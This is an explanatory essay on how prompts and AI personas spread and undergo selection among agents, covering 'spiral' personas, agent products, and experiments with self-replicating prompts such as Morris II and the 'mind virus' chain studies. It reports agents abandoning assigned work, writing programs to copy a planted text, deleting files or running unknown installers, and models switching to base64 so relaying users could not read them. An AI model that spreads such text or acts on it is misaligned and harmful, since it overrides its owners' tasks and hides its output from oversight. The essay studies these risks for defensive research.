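# How agent autonomy could intensify memetic selection on language-model text

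## What is memetic selection on language-model text?

Memetic selection on language-model text is the process by which some prompts, phrases and instructions become more common because they leave more copies than others as they pass between AI models and people. "Memetic" comes from "meme", a word the biologist Richard Dawkins coined in 1976 for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation. Until recently, people made most copies of a prompt by pasting it into a new conversation or posting it where others would find it. AI systems can now post, exchange messages and keep their own files without a person approving each step. Whether that changes which text survives depends on how models use text and on what biologists mean by selection.

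### Models, contexts and agents

A language model is a program that produces text after learning from a very large body of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network when the model makes mistakes. These strengths are the model's weights. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so two conversations with the same model differ mainly because the model is working from different text.

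That text is called the context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines context as the tokens (words and fragments of words) that the model works from when it produces output. Space in the context is scarce because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and recalls the contents less accurately as the window fills up.

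The system prompt is the part of the context that holds standing instructions, usually from the developer or operator rather than the user. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) calls it "the primary instrument of behavioral control" because it sets out the agent's identity, limits, safety rules and working conventions. OpenDev, the coding agent in that paper, builds its system prompt when an agent starts by selecting the sections that apply, loading them from template files and joining them together. With this design, editing one file changes the agent's standing instructions without changing the model. A model's persona is the character it presents when a given text is in its context.

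An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads its context and calls a tool, for example to search the web, edit a file or message another agent. The software adds the result to the context, which the model reads before taking its next step. A person may have set the task, but nobody has to approve each action.

### Where a text pattern can sit

A text pattern is a prompt, instruction, phrase or set of ideas that spreads in whole or in part. Its host is the model, agent or person that carries it, and each transmission to a new host is a hop. Between hops, a pattern can sit in a live context, a file, a public post or training data.

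In a live context, the pattern affects what the model writes next, but it disappears when the session ends, and sometimes sooner. When a context is nearly full, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has the model summarise it and starts a new context from the summary. The summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool results, so a stray phrase may not survive the summary.

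A pattern lasts longer in a file, because agents can write notes outside the context and read them back after a reset. Anthropic offers a memory tool that lets Claude create, read, update and delete such files. A pattern persists more reliably in an instruction file, which the agent can edit and the software loads into the system prompt every time the agent wakes, whether or not the agent looks for it. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used memory files to measure whether teams of coding agents had adopted an idea. They warned each agent that its context was about to be lost and gave it one last turn to write in its file. They counted the agent as a host only if the file clearly advocated the idea.

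A public post affects no model until someone reads it, but it can reach many hosts, both people and agents, and can stay up long after the agent that wrote it has shut down.

Training data is the slowest route. Developers train new models partly on web text, so this year's posts may shape the weights of next year's models, which could then produce the pattern without a prompt for it in their context. In *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to AI personas, Raymond Douglas points out that this can happen by default, without the persona intending it.

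### What selection requires

Natural selection can occur without genes or organisms. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals vary, variants differ in their rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. He did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and wrote that a population would evolve whether the likeness was Mendelian or cultural. He did not require scarcity either. Two bacterial strains in a surplus of nutrient broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

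In text, variation means that versions of a pattern differ in wording, length, tone or content. Models readily produce such variation because they tend to rephrase. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024) repeatedly gave small models their own last output as the next prompt. The largest, Mistral 7B, kept alternating between "essential" and "vital" while the meaning barely changed.

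Inheritance means that a new copy resembles the version it came from more than it resembles other versions in circulation. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, argues that this comparative likeness is enough, with no absolute standard of accuracy. He also loosens Lewontin's third principle by arguing that if tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, height evolves even if the tall have no advantage in the next generation. Researchers have long disputed whether people and models copy culture faithfully enough to meet even the comparative test.

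The remaining condition is a difference in reproduction, meaning that some versions leave more copies than others because of how they differ. The speed of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that both split into two offspring, one after a day and the other after two days. The faster type grows by a factor of 2 per day and the slower by √2, or about 1.41. After ten days, a single founder of the faster type has 1,024 descendants and a founder of the slower type has 32. Similarly, a prompt that hosts pass on within the hour can overtake one that they pass on within the week, even if each host passes either prompt to the same number of others, as long as both prompts are growing in number.

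Deletion alone is a weaker case of selection. Godfrey-Smith sees only part of natural selection in a population where one type dies off faster and nothing reproduces. A moderator who removes one kind of post changes the mix on a forum, but selection in the full sense occurs only when the remaining posts give rise to new ones.

A variant's advantage also depends on its setting. Lewontin cites test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules. An ordinary molecule and a mutant both doubled in number every minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. For text, the setting includes the host model, the instructions it already has, and the people and agents around it, so a pattern that spreads well on one model may not spread at all on another.

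### Replicators and memes

Dawkins (1976), in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, argued that the gene is only one example of a replicator, which is anything whose copies influence how often it is copied again. He called cultural replicators memes and gave tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots as examples. He listed three qualities that help a replicator do well: longevity, fecundity (the number of copies it leaves) and copying-fidelity. The longevity of any one copy matters little compared with fecundity. For example, a tune can last for centuries even though each copy in a person's head dies with that person.

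In Dawkins's account, memes compete because attention is limited. He compared the human brain to a computer with limited time and storage, and added that newspaper column-inches and library shelves are scarce too. The comparison applies almost literally to a context window. Dawkins also defined a single meme loosely. If a broadcaster uses one phrase from Beethoven's Ninth Symphony as its call sign, that phrase is itself a meme. By the same reasoning, one line of a long prompt can spread as a meme.

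Dawkins admitted that he was on "shaky ground" about how faithfully memes are copied, because people change ideas as they repeat them, as he had changed those of the biologist Robert Trivers. Low fidelity is less of a problem than it might seem. Godfrey-Smith holds that selection needs only offspring that resemble their parents, not replicators in the strict sense. Dawkins also warned that calling memes "selfish" is a figure of speech, because selection can make a replicator behave as if it had a purpose when it has none.

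### One pattern through two copies

In an invented example of a harmless pattern, an agent that writes summaries for a gardening club has a line in its instruction file telling it to end each summary with the fact most in need of checking. It mentions the habit in a post on a shared message board. A second agent reads the post and makes the first copy, a note in its memory file that a good summary closes with its weakest fact. Later the second agent describes the habit in a message to a third. The third agent stores the second copy, which adds that the closing line should start with the label "Check this".

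The wording varied at both hops, and the second hop added the label. Both copies inherited the habit of ending with a doubtful fact. Selection has not happened yet, because the two successive copies form a single line of descent. It can begin once the labelled and unlabelled versions circulate side by side. The label is visible in every summary, while the habit alone is easy to miss, so suppose that each host of the labelled version passes it to four new hosts and each host of the unlabelled version passes it to one. Suppose also that copying is imperfect, so that four in five copies of the labelled version keep the label and one in twenty copies of the unlabelled version gain it.

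If each version starts with 100 hosts, the next generation has 500 copies, of which 320 + 5 = 325 have the label. The label's share therefore rises from 50% to 65%. If every host passed its version to just one other, the share would fall to 42.5%, because more copies lose the label than gain it. If one copy in five had a label regardless of which version it came from, there would be no inheritance, and the share would be 20% however many copies the labelled version produced. In the first case, selection favours the label because it is easy to see, and the summaries need not be any more accurate as a result.

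### The pattern and the persona

Douglas was writing about "spiral personas", AI characters that spread between chatbot users and between models, often with talk of spirals and recursion. The writer Adele Lopez had documented them and likened them to parasites. Douglas argues that what replicates is a pattern of information that can live in both people and models. The model and the person under the persona's influence are the medium the pattern lives in. The persona looks like the parasite because it reappears in each new conversation, but Douglas considers it more like a symptom.

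Papadopoulos and colleagues similarly distinguish the property that makes an idea spread from the other changes it causes in its host, which they also compare to symptoms. Biology has an older pair of terms for a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates the replicator from the "interactor", the entity that interacts directly with the environment and whose success determines which replicators are passed on. On that reading, "symptom" slightly understates the persona's role, because a charming persona may be the reason people pass the text on.

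Selection depends on how many copies a pattern leaves, and a persona's intentions matter only so far as they affect that number. Douglas therefore concludes that a persona that sincerely seeks peaceful coexistence can belong to a pattern that selection has favoured for aggressive spread. Sincerity could even help the pattern spread, since a sincere persona would pass screening for deception. Real or apparent distress might also help, if it moves hosts to act. One commenter on the essay instead expected insincerity to help, because a persona aware of its role could plan its spread and merely act as though it cared. Which effect is larger would depend on how well hosts detect insincerity, and the argument does not settle that. A persona's good character is therefore poor evidence about the pattern behind it, but this does not show that friendly personas are usually dangerous, and Douglas grants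 that their arguments may still deserve a hearing.

### Spreading, selection and adaptation

Discussions of language-model text often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that it spreads, that it is under selection, and that it adapts.

Spreading is the easiest to show, because it only requires counting new hosts and tracing where they got the text. A prompt can spread widely without rival versions, for instance because a popular account posted it.

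Selection requires rival versions of a text, some of which are copied more than others because of the text itself, and this difference must persist from copy to copy. Chance and the models' own habits can produce similar patterns. In the experiments of Stenzel and colleagues, a model that read only its own output soon began to give near-identical replies, after a median of 13 rounds for the smallest model. There was only one line of descent, so there were no rival versions to select between, and the text recurred because the model kept returning to the same form. The researchers also let three models rewrite a shared pool of prompts. One pool that began with passages from the Declaration of Human Rights ended, more than 900 messages later, in discussion of faulty web-page code. Texts could compete in these pools, but the pools were tiny, and the researchers left a fuller evolutionary comparison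 to later work.

A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* raises the same doubt about spiral personas, attributing the behaviour to the way training had shaped one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and saying that new cases largely stopped when that model was retired. This is fair evidence that the host model mattered a great deal, but it does not exclude selection, since a parasite can also die out with its host. A cleaner test would put different versions of the text into the same model and see whether some consistently produce more copies.

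Adaptation, the most demanding claim, means that changes accumulate over many copies, so that later versions spread better than their ancestors. Papadopoulos and colleagues deliberately produced something like this by having a language model rewrite a pool of candidate prompts over successive generations and scoring the results by how well they spread. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretically important difference between natural and artificial selection, so this counts as selection. But the researchers supplied the scoring and the repeated rounds, and a population of agents left to itself might have neither.

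An agent could also improve text by deliberately rewriting it to be more persuasive. Godfrey-Smith notes that selection can still act on such directed changes, though it may then explain less of the result. Douglas, replying to a commenter who expected deliberate rewriting to dominate, was "very unsure" but guessed that one agent's reasoning would cover only a small part of the search and that selection would still account for much of the improvement. Distinguishing selection from deliberate rewriting would require a record of the versions that failed as well as those that spread.

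## What changes when no human relays each copy?

### The Spiral personas of 2025

When the "spiral personas" that Douglas compared to parasites spread in 2025, people relayed nearly every copy. The fullest description of them is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). To learn what chatbots were writing to users who seemed to be losing touch with reality, Lopez searched through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit. Lopez did this by hand, without AI help, in case a model distorted the results. Most of the cases did not involve psychosis, but they shared a persona with a recognisable style, which often wrote about its own awareness, and a user who posted on its behalf.

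Lopez found almost no cases of this pattern before January 2025, a small number over the next few months, and a sharp rise at the start of April. The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT on March 27, and on April 10 it let the chatbot remember past conversations. Users credited the memory feature, but Lopez thought the March update fitted the timing better.

In a typical case, a user reported in April that a persona had "awakened" in their chatbot. In May the user introduced it on several forums, with a short preamble of their own and a long text by the model. By June the pair had a project, which often involved spreading more such text. Lopez used "seeds" for short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. "Spores" were stored descriptions that let a particular persona resume in a new conversation or on another company's model.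 Users posted both, and some set up forums and websites to share them. A reader who pasted a seed into a chatbot could start the same sequence.

People also relayed conversations between personas by copying each reply from one to the other. Lopez suspected that the elaborate openings and sign-offs partly served to show users which text to copy. In one exchange the two models switched to base64, an encoding people cannot read at sight, and Lopez presumed that the users no longer knew what they were relaying.

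One commenter on the essay described doing the same work alone, feeding transcripts from one model to the next and then having a model condense the persona into a text that took up less of the context. This text brought the persona back on models from five companies, though models that reason at length before answering tended to drop the persona.

Lopez's method can establish that such text circulated, but it provides much less evidence about why. Searching for a recognisable style misses users who kept their persona private, and it cannot count readers who saw a seed and ignored it. Lopez also found few full transcripts, so it was rarely possible to tell whether a persona came from a seed or from the model's own tendencies. This gap is serious because Lopez believed that GPT-4o produced these personas unprompted and that their main themes had arisen independently in most cases. Some users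 were upset to find insights they considered their own in other people's posts.

Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced the right kind of persona. That suggests seeds can work, but not that most personas came from one. Lopez left open whether the shared vocabulary came from copying or from models converging on the same words. Another commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold while passing on little information, because those proteins already had the potential to misfold. If that is right, a seed can spread widely but selection has little variation to act on, since different seeds would produce much the same persona.

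### What the human relay did

A human relay is a person who carries a text from one model or conversation to the next. In the Spiral case, the relay chose what to pass on, set the pace, did the copying and limited the number of hosts.

People argued most about why users chose to pass the texts on. A commenter known as nostalgebraist objected that Lopez had described the texts closely but said little about why people spread them. Nostalgebraist argued that an account of the spread has to explain why users passed on this material and not the hundreds of other things they read that day, and guessed that they believed they were helping sentient beings in trouble. Lopez replied that users acted partly out of altruism, but also out of a sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged.

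The pace was slow because people read, hesitate and have other things to do. In Lopez's account, the typical user took weeks to go from a first awakening to distributing seeds. Generation time is the average time between a host receiving a pattern and passing it on. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas considers generation times of days to weeks and notes that this allows few reproductive cycles while the affected population stays small.

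A person who relays a seed is slow but can reproduce every character by pasting it, whereas a model that retells it usually changes the words. Removing the person may therefore make copying faster but less accurate.

Models were plentiful, but a shortage of willing people limited the number of hosts. Lopez roughly estimated, for another purpose, that there were 15.8 billion GPT-4o conversations between April 1 and August 7, 2025. The estimate assumes 190 million daily users who each start one conversation a day, with 65% of them on that model. Nearly all of those conversations could have hosted a persona for an hour or so, but very few had a user who would carry the text any further.

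### Posting, messaging, remembering and prompting

An agent that can post does the copying itself, and it also chooses what to copy if nobody tells it what to post. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Altsoph's *Moltbook Anatomy* reports that owners there give an agent access once and can only watch afterwards, so they are never asked to approve a particular text. Posting also lets a text spread to more hosts, since one post can reach many agents whose owners have never met.

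When two agents message each other directly, the exchange is faster because neither has to wait for a person to paste the reply. kody.exchange, a service that sells temporary chatrooms for agents, advertises itself as a way to stop copying and pasting between them. A person still has to pass on the invitation, and the service tells agents to treat incoming messages as data, not as orders. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, quotes a user who had his personal agent ask his sister's agent for her Netflix code, so a person still chose the message that the agents delivered.

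Messaging raises the number of hosts a text can reach, but by less than posting does, because an agent can usually message only the agents that someone has connected it to. These groups of connected agents are growing. TalkTo, another messaging service, offers shared channels for 18 agent products, including coding agents and personal assistants from competing companies.

An agent with persistent memory can bring a pattern back after a conversation ends, which users previously did with spores. Memory lets a host keep making contacts for weeks instead of one session, though it doesn't make any single copy faster. In early 2026 altsoph found a Moltbook agent that reread its memory file each time it started up and posted nearly identical messages every few hours. There is no evidence that other agents adopted the messages, but the agent stayed active without anyone tending it.

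An agent that prompts other models can create a host where none existed. When it hands part of a task to a second model, it writes that model's instructions, so it selects and copies text in one step without needing to find a willing reader. The cost of running models then limits the number of hosts. But many of these hosts leave no further copies, because they report back and shut down with no files or contacts of their own.

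None of this replaces the human pace unless the agent can start work without waiting for its owner to type something.

### What widely used agents do unasked in late 2026

OpenClaw is an assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. According to its documentation page *Heartbeat migration*, setting up the software creates a job called "Proactive check" that wakes the main agent every 30 minutes by default. Earlier documentation gave the same interval, or an hour with some logins. Each job has a private notepad, which the agent can rewrite and the software adds to the context on every run. A pattern in the notepad would return to the context at each wake-up until the agent or its owner removed it. The owner can restrict the job's hours or delete it permanently.

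At the end of January 2026, altsoph counted at least tens of thousands of confirmed OpenClaw installations and guessed the true number was perhaps a hundred times higher. That range is too wide to rely on much, and the estimate is almost a year old.

Dots are personal agents that OpenAI launched inside ChatGPT in September 2026. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working while its user is away (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Dots can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). On December 2, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to the $20 plan. They are also on by default for large business customers (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Dots will later get their own email addresses so that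 users can forward messages to them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). If outsiders could also write to those addresses, their text would reach the agents directly.

Meta launched its competing agent, Muse, on September 8, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as proactive. Muse books, buys and negotiates for its user from a separate virtual machine, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half.

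There are fewer active hosts than accounts. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it daily (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). With 10 million accounts, that would be 2.5 million agents in daily use.

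Even those 2.5 million agents cannot all send text out freely. OpenClaw's default check reports to the owner in a direct message. Keverenge reports that Dots use read-only tools for unprompted background research, and users can set rules that require approval for other actions. Many personal agents can therefore take in strangers' text without a person relaying or watching it, but their output is more restricted, often goes to the owner, and remains partly under the owner's control.

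The control is imperfect. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, November 2026) describes internal Meta posts in which staff reported that Muse had read Signal chats and posted bank balances. Meta called the incidents isolated. They involved private data rather than a spreading text, but they show an agent passing on material its user had not chosen to share.

### The arithmetic of spread

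Epidemiologists use a simple model to work out whether an infection will grow, and it applies equally well to a text pattern. The transmission probability, p, is the chance that one contact turns a new agent into a host able to pass the pattern on. If a host makes c such contacts while it carries the pattern, the average number of new hosts it produces is the reproduction number:

R = c × p

The pattern grows only if R is above 1, which means that each host needs more than 1/p contacts.

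With human relays, p has two stages, because a person has to decide to try the text and the model then has to take it up. If one reader in 100 tries a seed and half of the attempts work, p is 0.5%, and each host has to reach more than 200 readers for the number of hosts to grow. Now suppose agents on a message board read everything automatically, and one in 50 takes the seed up and can pass it on. Then p is 2%, and each host has to reach just over 50 agents, even though the seed is no more persuasive.

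Agents could also be less likely to take up a seed than models in a chat. A person who pastes a seed into an empty conversation gives the model little else to work from, while an agent meets the same text among emails, web pages and instructions from its owner. If one agent in 1,000 became a host, each host would have to reach more than 1,000 agents for the seed to spread. Only experiments can measure this probability, p, for agents. Lopez's trials are a poor guide to it because a seed can bring out a persona without making the model pass anything on.

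The second part of the model adds time. If g is the generation time and hosts never run out, the number of hosts after time t is the starting number multiplied by

R^(t/g)

The invented example below covers 84 days, which is 12 generations if hosts pass patterns on weekly and 84 if they pass them on daily.

| | Weekly copying | Daily copying |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts if R = 1.2 | about 9 times as many | about 4.5 million times as many |
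| Hosts if R = 0.8 | about 7% of the starting number | effectively none |
| Gain of a version whose R is 10% higher than its rival's | about 3-fold | about 3,000-fold |

Copying seven times as fast raises the growth factor to the seventh power, which is why the first row changes so much. In the second row, the same speed makes the pattern die out sooner. If a pattern starts in 1,000 hosts and R is 0.8, the expected number of hosts falls below one after 31 generations, which takes about seven months with weekly copying and one month with daily copying. A pattern will therefore disappear sooner among agents that copy quickly but rarely succeed than it would among people.

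The model is least reliable at the start and end of a pattern's spread. At the start, hosts are few and chance matters a great deal. If the number of new hosts per host follows a Poisson distribution, a pattern with an R of 1.2 that starts from a single host still dies out about 69% of the time. With 20 starting hosts, the risk is below 0.1%. Agents that can post widely may therefore matter as much for giving a new pattern enough early hosts as for speeding up its later spread.

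Hosts eventually run out. Growing 4.5 million-fold from one host would take 4.5 million agents, more than the roughly 4 million people who used Muse each week in the autumn. As more agents carry the pattern, or have carried it and will not take it up again, more contacts fail to spread it. At an R of 1.2, growth stops once these agents make up one in six of the total.

A pattern's generation time can be longer than the half hour between a host's wake-ups. The pattern could go through 4,032 generations in 84 days only if a host passed it on at every waking, and most scheduled checks end with nothing to report. A host that keeps a pattern in memory for months makes more contacts, which raises R, but the later contacts also lengthen the average generation time.

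Computing costs also limit how far a pattern can spread. OpenAI has described Dots as "compute-heavy", and Forlini reports that the company now sends some of their tasks to cheaper models. A pattern spreading among Dots would compete for a budget of model time, whereas the Spiral seeds competed for people's attention. It would also have to work on more than one model.

### Faster spread and stronger selection

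The last row of the table comes closest to what people mean when they say that autonomy will intensify selection. A version with a 10% advantage in each generation increases its share of copies far more in 84 generations than in 12. This holds even if both versions are dying out, although the winner may then have no hosts left. Daily copying speeds selection up but doesn't make it stronger, because the advantage in each generation is 10% in both columns.

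Selection in one generation is stronger when inherited traits cause larger differences in R between versions. If one version produces w times as many new hosts per generation as its rival, the ratio of its hosts to its rival's grows by a factor of w^n over n generations. Removing the human relay probably raises n, but it may raise or lower w.

A drop in w can cancel the effect of much faster copying. If people copy weekly and strongly prefer one version, so that w is 1.5, the ratio of that version to its rival grows about 130-fold in 12 weeks. If agents copy daily but barely prefer that version, so that w is 1.05, the ratio grows only about 60-fold in the same period, despite seven times as many generations. The agents would need a w of about 1.06 to match the people.

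Some traits that helped text spread through people would probably lose their advantage among agents, because human attention affects which text gets copied. If nostalgebraist is right, seeds did well when they persuaded readers that a sentient being needed help. Another commenter argued that successful versions would claim sentience whether or not the claim was true. Nostalgebraist replied that this prediction depends on what people tend to believe and how they act on it. Among agents, it would hold only if models respond to such claims in a similar way. If the sign-offs that Lopez noticed persisted because they showed users what to copy, they would not have that benefit between agents that can read and forward a whole message.

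People also filtered out some texts. Moderators and readers on ordinary forums quickly shut out the Spiral posts, which often led users to set up their own forums. Douglas adds that a pattern that no longer depends on people faces no selection pressure against harming them.

Selection could also grow stronger without people. Whether a person passes something on depends partly on things unrelated to its wording, such as their mood, their free time and who posted it. Many agents run on the same few models, so a phrase that makes one agent more likely to forward a message may have the same effect on many others. A small advantage would then recur each time the message is passed on, whereas among people other influences might outweigh it. This argument is based on how agents are built, and Lopez's evidence doesn't test it. The same uniformity could equally lead agents to pass on every version,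 or to ignore them all.

Copying errors set a further limit, which faster copying cannot remove. In the gardening-club example, the label's share rose from 50% to 65% in one generation despite imperfect copying. If this continues, the share levels off at about 74% within four generations, because copying errors then remove the label as fast as selection adds it. Daily copying reaches that level in four days and weekly copying in four weeks. The 3,000-fold gain in the table holds only if every copy keeps the advantage. If models rewrite text so freely that successive copies barely resemble each other, the extra generations add very little.

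Whether autonomy intensifies selection therefore depends on three quantities that nobody can infer from user numbers: R for agent-only chains, the share of a version's advantage that survives each copy, and the size of that advantage when models choose. If R stays below 1, patterns disappear before selection has much time to act, unless people keep introducing them. If R is above 1 and copies are reasonably faithful, even a weak model preference could have more effect than a strong human one because it would apply many more times. Researchers could test this by giving the same prompts to people and agents and recording which versions each group passed on.

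## Can text pass from agent to agent over many hops?

In laboratory tests, text has passed through chains of ten agents without a human relay. A single successful copy is weak evidence of sustained spread, because researchers have usually set up the first agent to pass the text on. Growth depends on the probability of transmission at later hops, where ordinary agents have picked up the text from other agents. Researchers began testing this kind of spread in 2024, and the most detailed measurements date from August 2026.

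### The demonstrations of 2024

In 2024, three research groups showed that prompts or images could copy themselves between applications built on language models. They tested this in simulations or on their own machines, with models that are now old.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents that could process images as well as text in *Agent Smith*. In each round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair retrieved an image from its album and asked the other a question about it, and the software then saved the image in the second agent's album. The researchers placed one specially altered image in one agent's album. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents had the image and were producing harmful questions and answers.

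Gu and colleagues also derived the conditions under which such an image would die out. Let β be the chance that a carrier who asks the question passes the image to its partner, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image each round, for example because newer images push it out of a full album. A carrier asks the question in half of all rounds, so at first it creates β/2 new carriers per round, and it keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average. The image's reproduction number, R, is β/(2γ), and the image persists only if β is greater than 2γ. For example, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, R is 4 and the share of agents carrying the image levels off at 75%. If every transfer succeeds and no agent ever loses the image, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

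Cohen, Bitton and Nassi ran a similar experiment with email assistants in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). They named their self-copying prompt Morris II after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. They tested it on virtual machines, using their own emails and an email application they had written.

In one version, the assistant saved incoming emails in a database and searched it for relevant messages whenever it drafted a reply. If the search returned an email containing the prompt, the model copied the prompt into its reply, which then entered the recipient's database. Cohen and colleagues call this passive spread, because a newly compromised assistant sends nothing until another email triggers a search. In the other version, the model's output determined what the application did next, so the prompt could cause the application to forward it immediately.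 In a later version of *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen (2025) reported that each compromised assistant compromised 20 more within one to three days.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024) tested self-copying prompts in pipelines, where each agent hands its work to the next. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, a prompt without a copying instruction rarely got past the second agent. Prompts with one could go further, but they stopped spreading if any agent failed to pass them on.

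Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town where 10 to 50 agents chatted in random pairs and only one agent carried the prompt at the start. The software scored each agent's memories for importance, relevance and recency, and put the top three in that agent's context. When the prompt manipulated its own importance score, it reached every agent after about five turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. Without this manipulation, the number of agents carrying the prompt soon fell to zero.

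### Copying by software and copying by choice

Software did much of the copying in these demonstrations. In *Agent Smith*, the second agent's album received an exact copy of the image whatever the agent said about it. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish this from cases where an agent adopts an idea and then tries to persuade others of it.

Which versions of a text survive depends on whether the application or the agents decide what to pass on. When an application stores messages and retrieves them by search, the transmission probability, p, depends heavily on how often the search returns the text. Selection would then favour versions that match many searches or get high importance scores, even if models would never repeat them unprompted. When agents decide, selection favours versions that models accept, retain and later repeat.

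Spread by storage is easier to stop because a developer can change how an application saves or ranks messages for every agent that uses it. In Lee and Tiwari's town, how memories were scored determined whether the prompt reached everyone or disappeared. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect persuasion to become more important as developers block the easier routes and agents gain more autonomy.

The two often overlap in practice. The database in Morris II stored and retrieved the prompt, but the model still had to reproduce it in a reply. An agent that accepts an idea in conversation can also write a program that copies the idea mechanically, as some agents did in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

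### A team of six coding agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied "mind viruses", their term for texts that spread through ordinary messages. They found it hard to predict which texts would spread, so they relied on the search mentioned earlier, in which a language model rewrites candidate texts and the ones that spread best go on to the next round.

In the first experiment, six agents shared a workspace for 30 turns each. Five had ordinary instructions and worked through a queue of coding tasks. They could edit files, run commands, keep a memory file and message each other. The sixth, the seeded agent, had the self-propagating text in its system prompt and could only send direct messages, so the text had to start spreading through those messages.

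The texts promoted four kinds of ideas: protecting whales, taking the moral status of AI seriously, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over people. At the end of each trial, another model scored every agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only agents with a 3 counted as having adopted the idea. The researchers also tried judging the full transcripts and questioning agents afterwards, but those results were noisier. The memory score is an imperfect measure of spread, because an agent could get a 3 for advocating an idea in its notes without raising it with another agent.

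The researchers compared two layouts. In the fully connected layout, the seeded agent could message all five other agents. In the separate layout, it could message only one, which had to pass the idea on for it to reach the remaining four.

Ideas spread readily in the fully connected layout, although harmful ones failed to spread on some models. In one trial with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, a text about whales led much of the team to abandon its coding tasks and start a project on whale sounds. Agents that had begun with ordinary instructions sent each other technical details for the project, so some later messages did not come from the seeded agent. In trials with a text about AI supremacy, some agents running Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote programs to copy the text into other files.

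Adoption was low in the separate layout because the text usually failed at the second hop, although the agent in the middle did convert others in some trials.

How the researchers found the texts probably contributed to this result. They had scored candidates in the fully connected layout, where a seeded agent could convert all five teammates itself. A text could therefore score well even if none of the converted teammates passed it on, and Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the seeded agent did much of the spreading directly. The fully connected result shows that one seeded agent can redirect a small team, but it is weak evidence that the idea would keep spreading without that agent.

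### A chain of agents that lose their context

The second experiment was designed to measure those later hops. Each agent had its own computer environment, with an empty memory file and an instruction file. The instruction file contained OpenClaw's default text, except for the seeded agent's, which contained only the self-propagating text.

An agent counted as a host if its saved files contained enough of the text to prompt it to pass the text on in its next session. In each session, the software connected a host to a new agent. Each had ten turns and could message the other, but neither had to. The software then wiped both agents' contexts, so a new host began its next session with only the files it had saved.

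If every host met several new agents, a successful text would soon require more sessions than the researchers could run. They therefore fixed the number of new agents in each generation and divided them evenly among the current hosts. With ten new agents per generation, for example, two hosts would meet five each. The researchers estimated p at each hop as the share of new agents that became hosts. The experiment did not measure R, because the researchers set the number of contacts per host.

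The researchers first tried six texts from the coding teams, which had not evolved to survive a context wipe. Two failed with the first new agent, and one lasted only a few hops. The other three lasted ten hops, but their original ideas came through only weakly. The researchers then ran a new search in the chain, scoring texts over two hops, and found some that lasted ten hops with most of the idea intact.

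They also tested four texts that asked agents to carry out an action. One led agents to save an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, and another secretly changed how their software labelled saved code. The other two led them to delete files or run an installer from an unknown source. The search found a version of each that spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

For these action texts, the share of new agents that became hosts fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The researchers attribute most of this drop to agents mixing the text with their default instructions. Later hosts often copied the text exactly, which helped keep its success rate steady.

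A steady rate matters because even a gradual decline would soon stop growth. Suppose p starts at 50% and each host meets three new agents, so R is 1.5. If p lost a fifth of its value at each hop, R would fall to 1.2 and then 0.96, and the number of hosts would begin to shrink. The chain results show no such decline for the most successful action texts. These results are less certain than the narrow error bars suggest, because the researchers calculated the error at each hop from the hosts that happened to survive the previous one. Repeating the whole chain would probably produce more variation.

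### Why the instruction file matters

Papadopoulos and colleagues broke down the attempts to spread the action texts by where the host kept the text.

| Where the host kept the text | Share of later hosts | New agent became a host | Host failed to pass it on | New agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file of the seeded agent | Not applicable | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Instruction file of a later host | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
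| Other files of a later host | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

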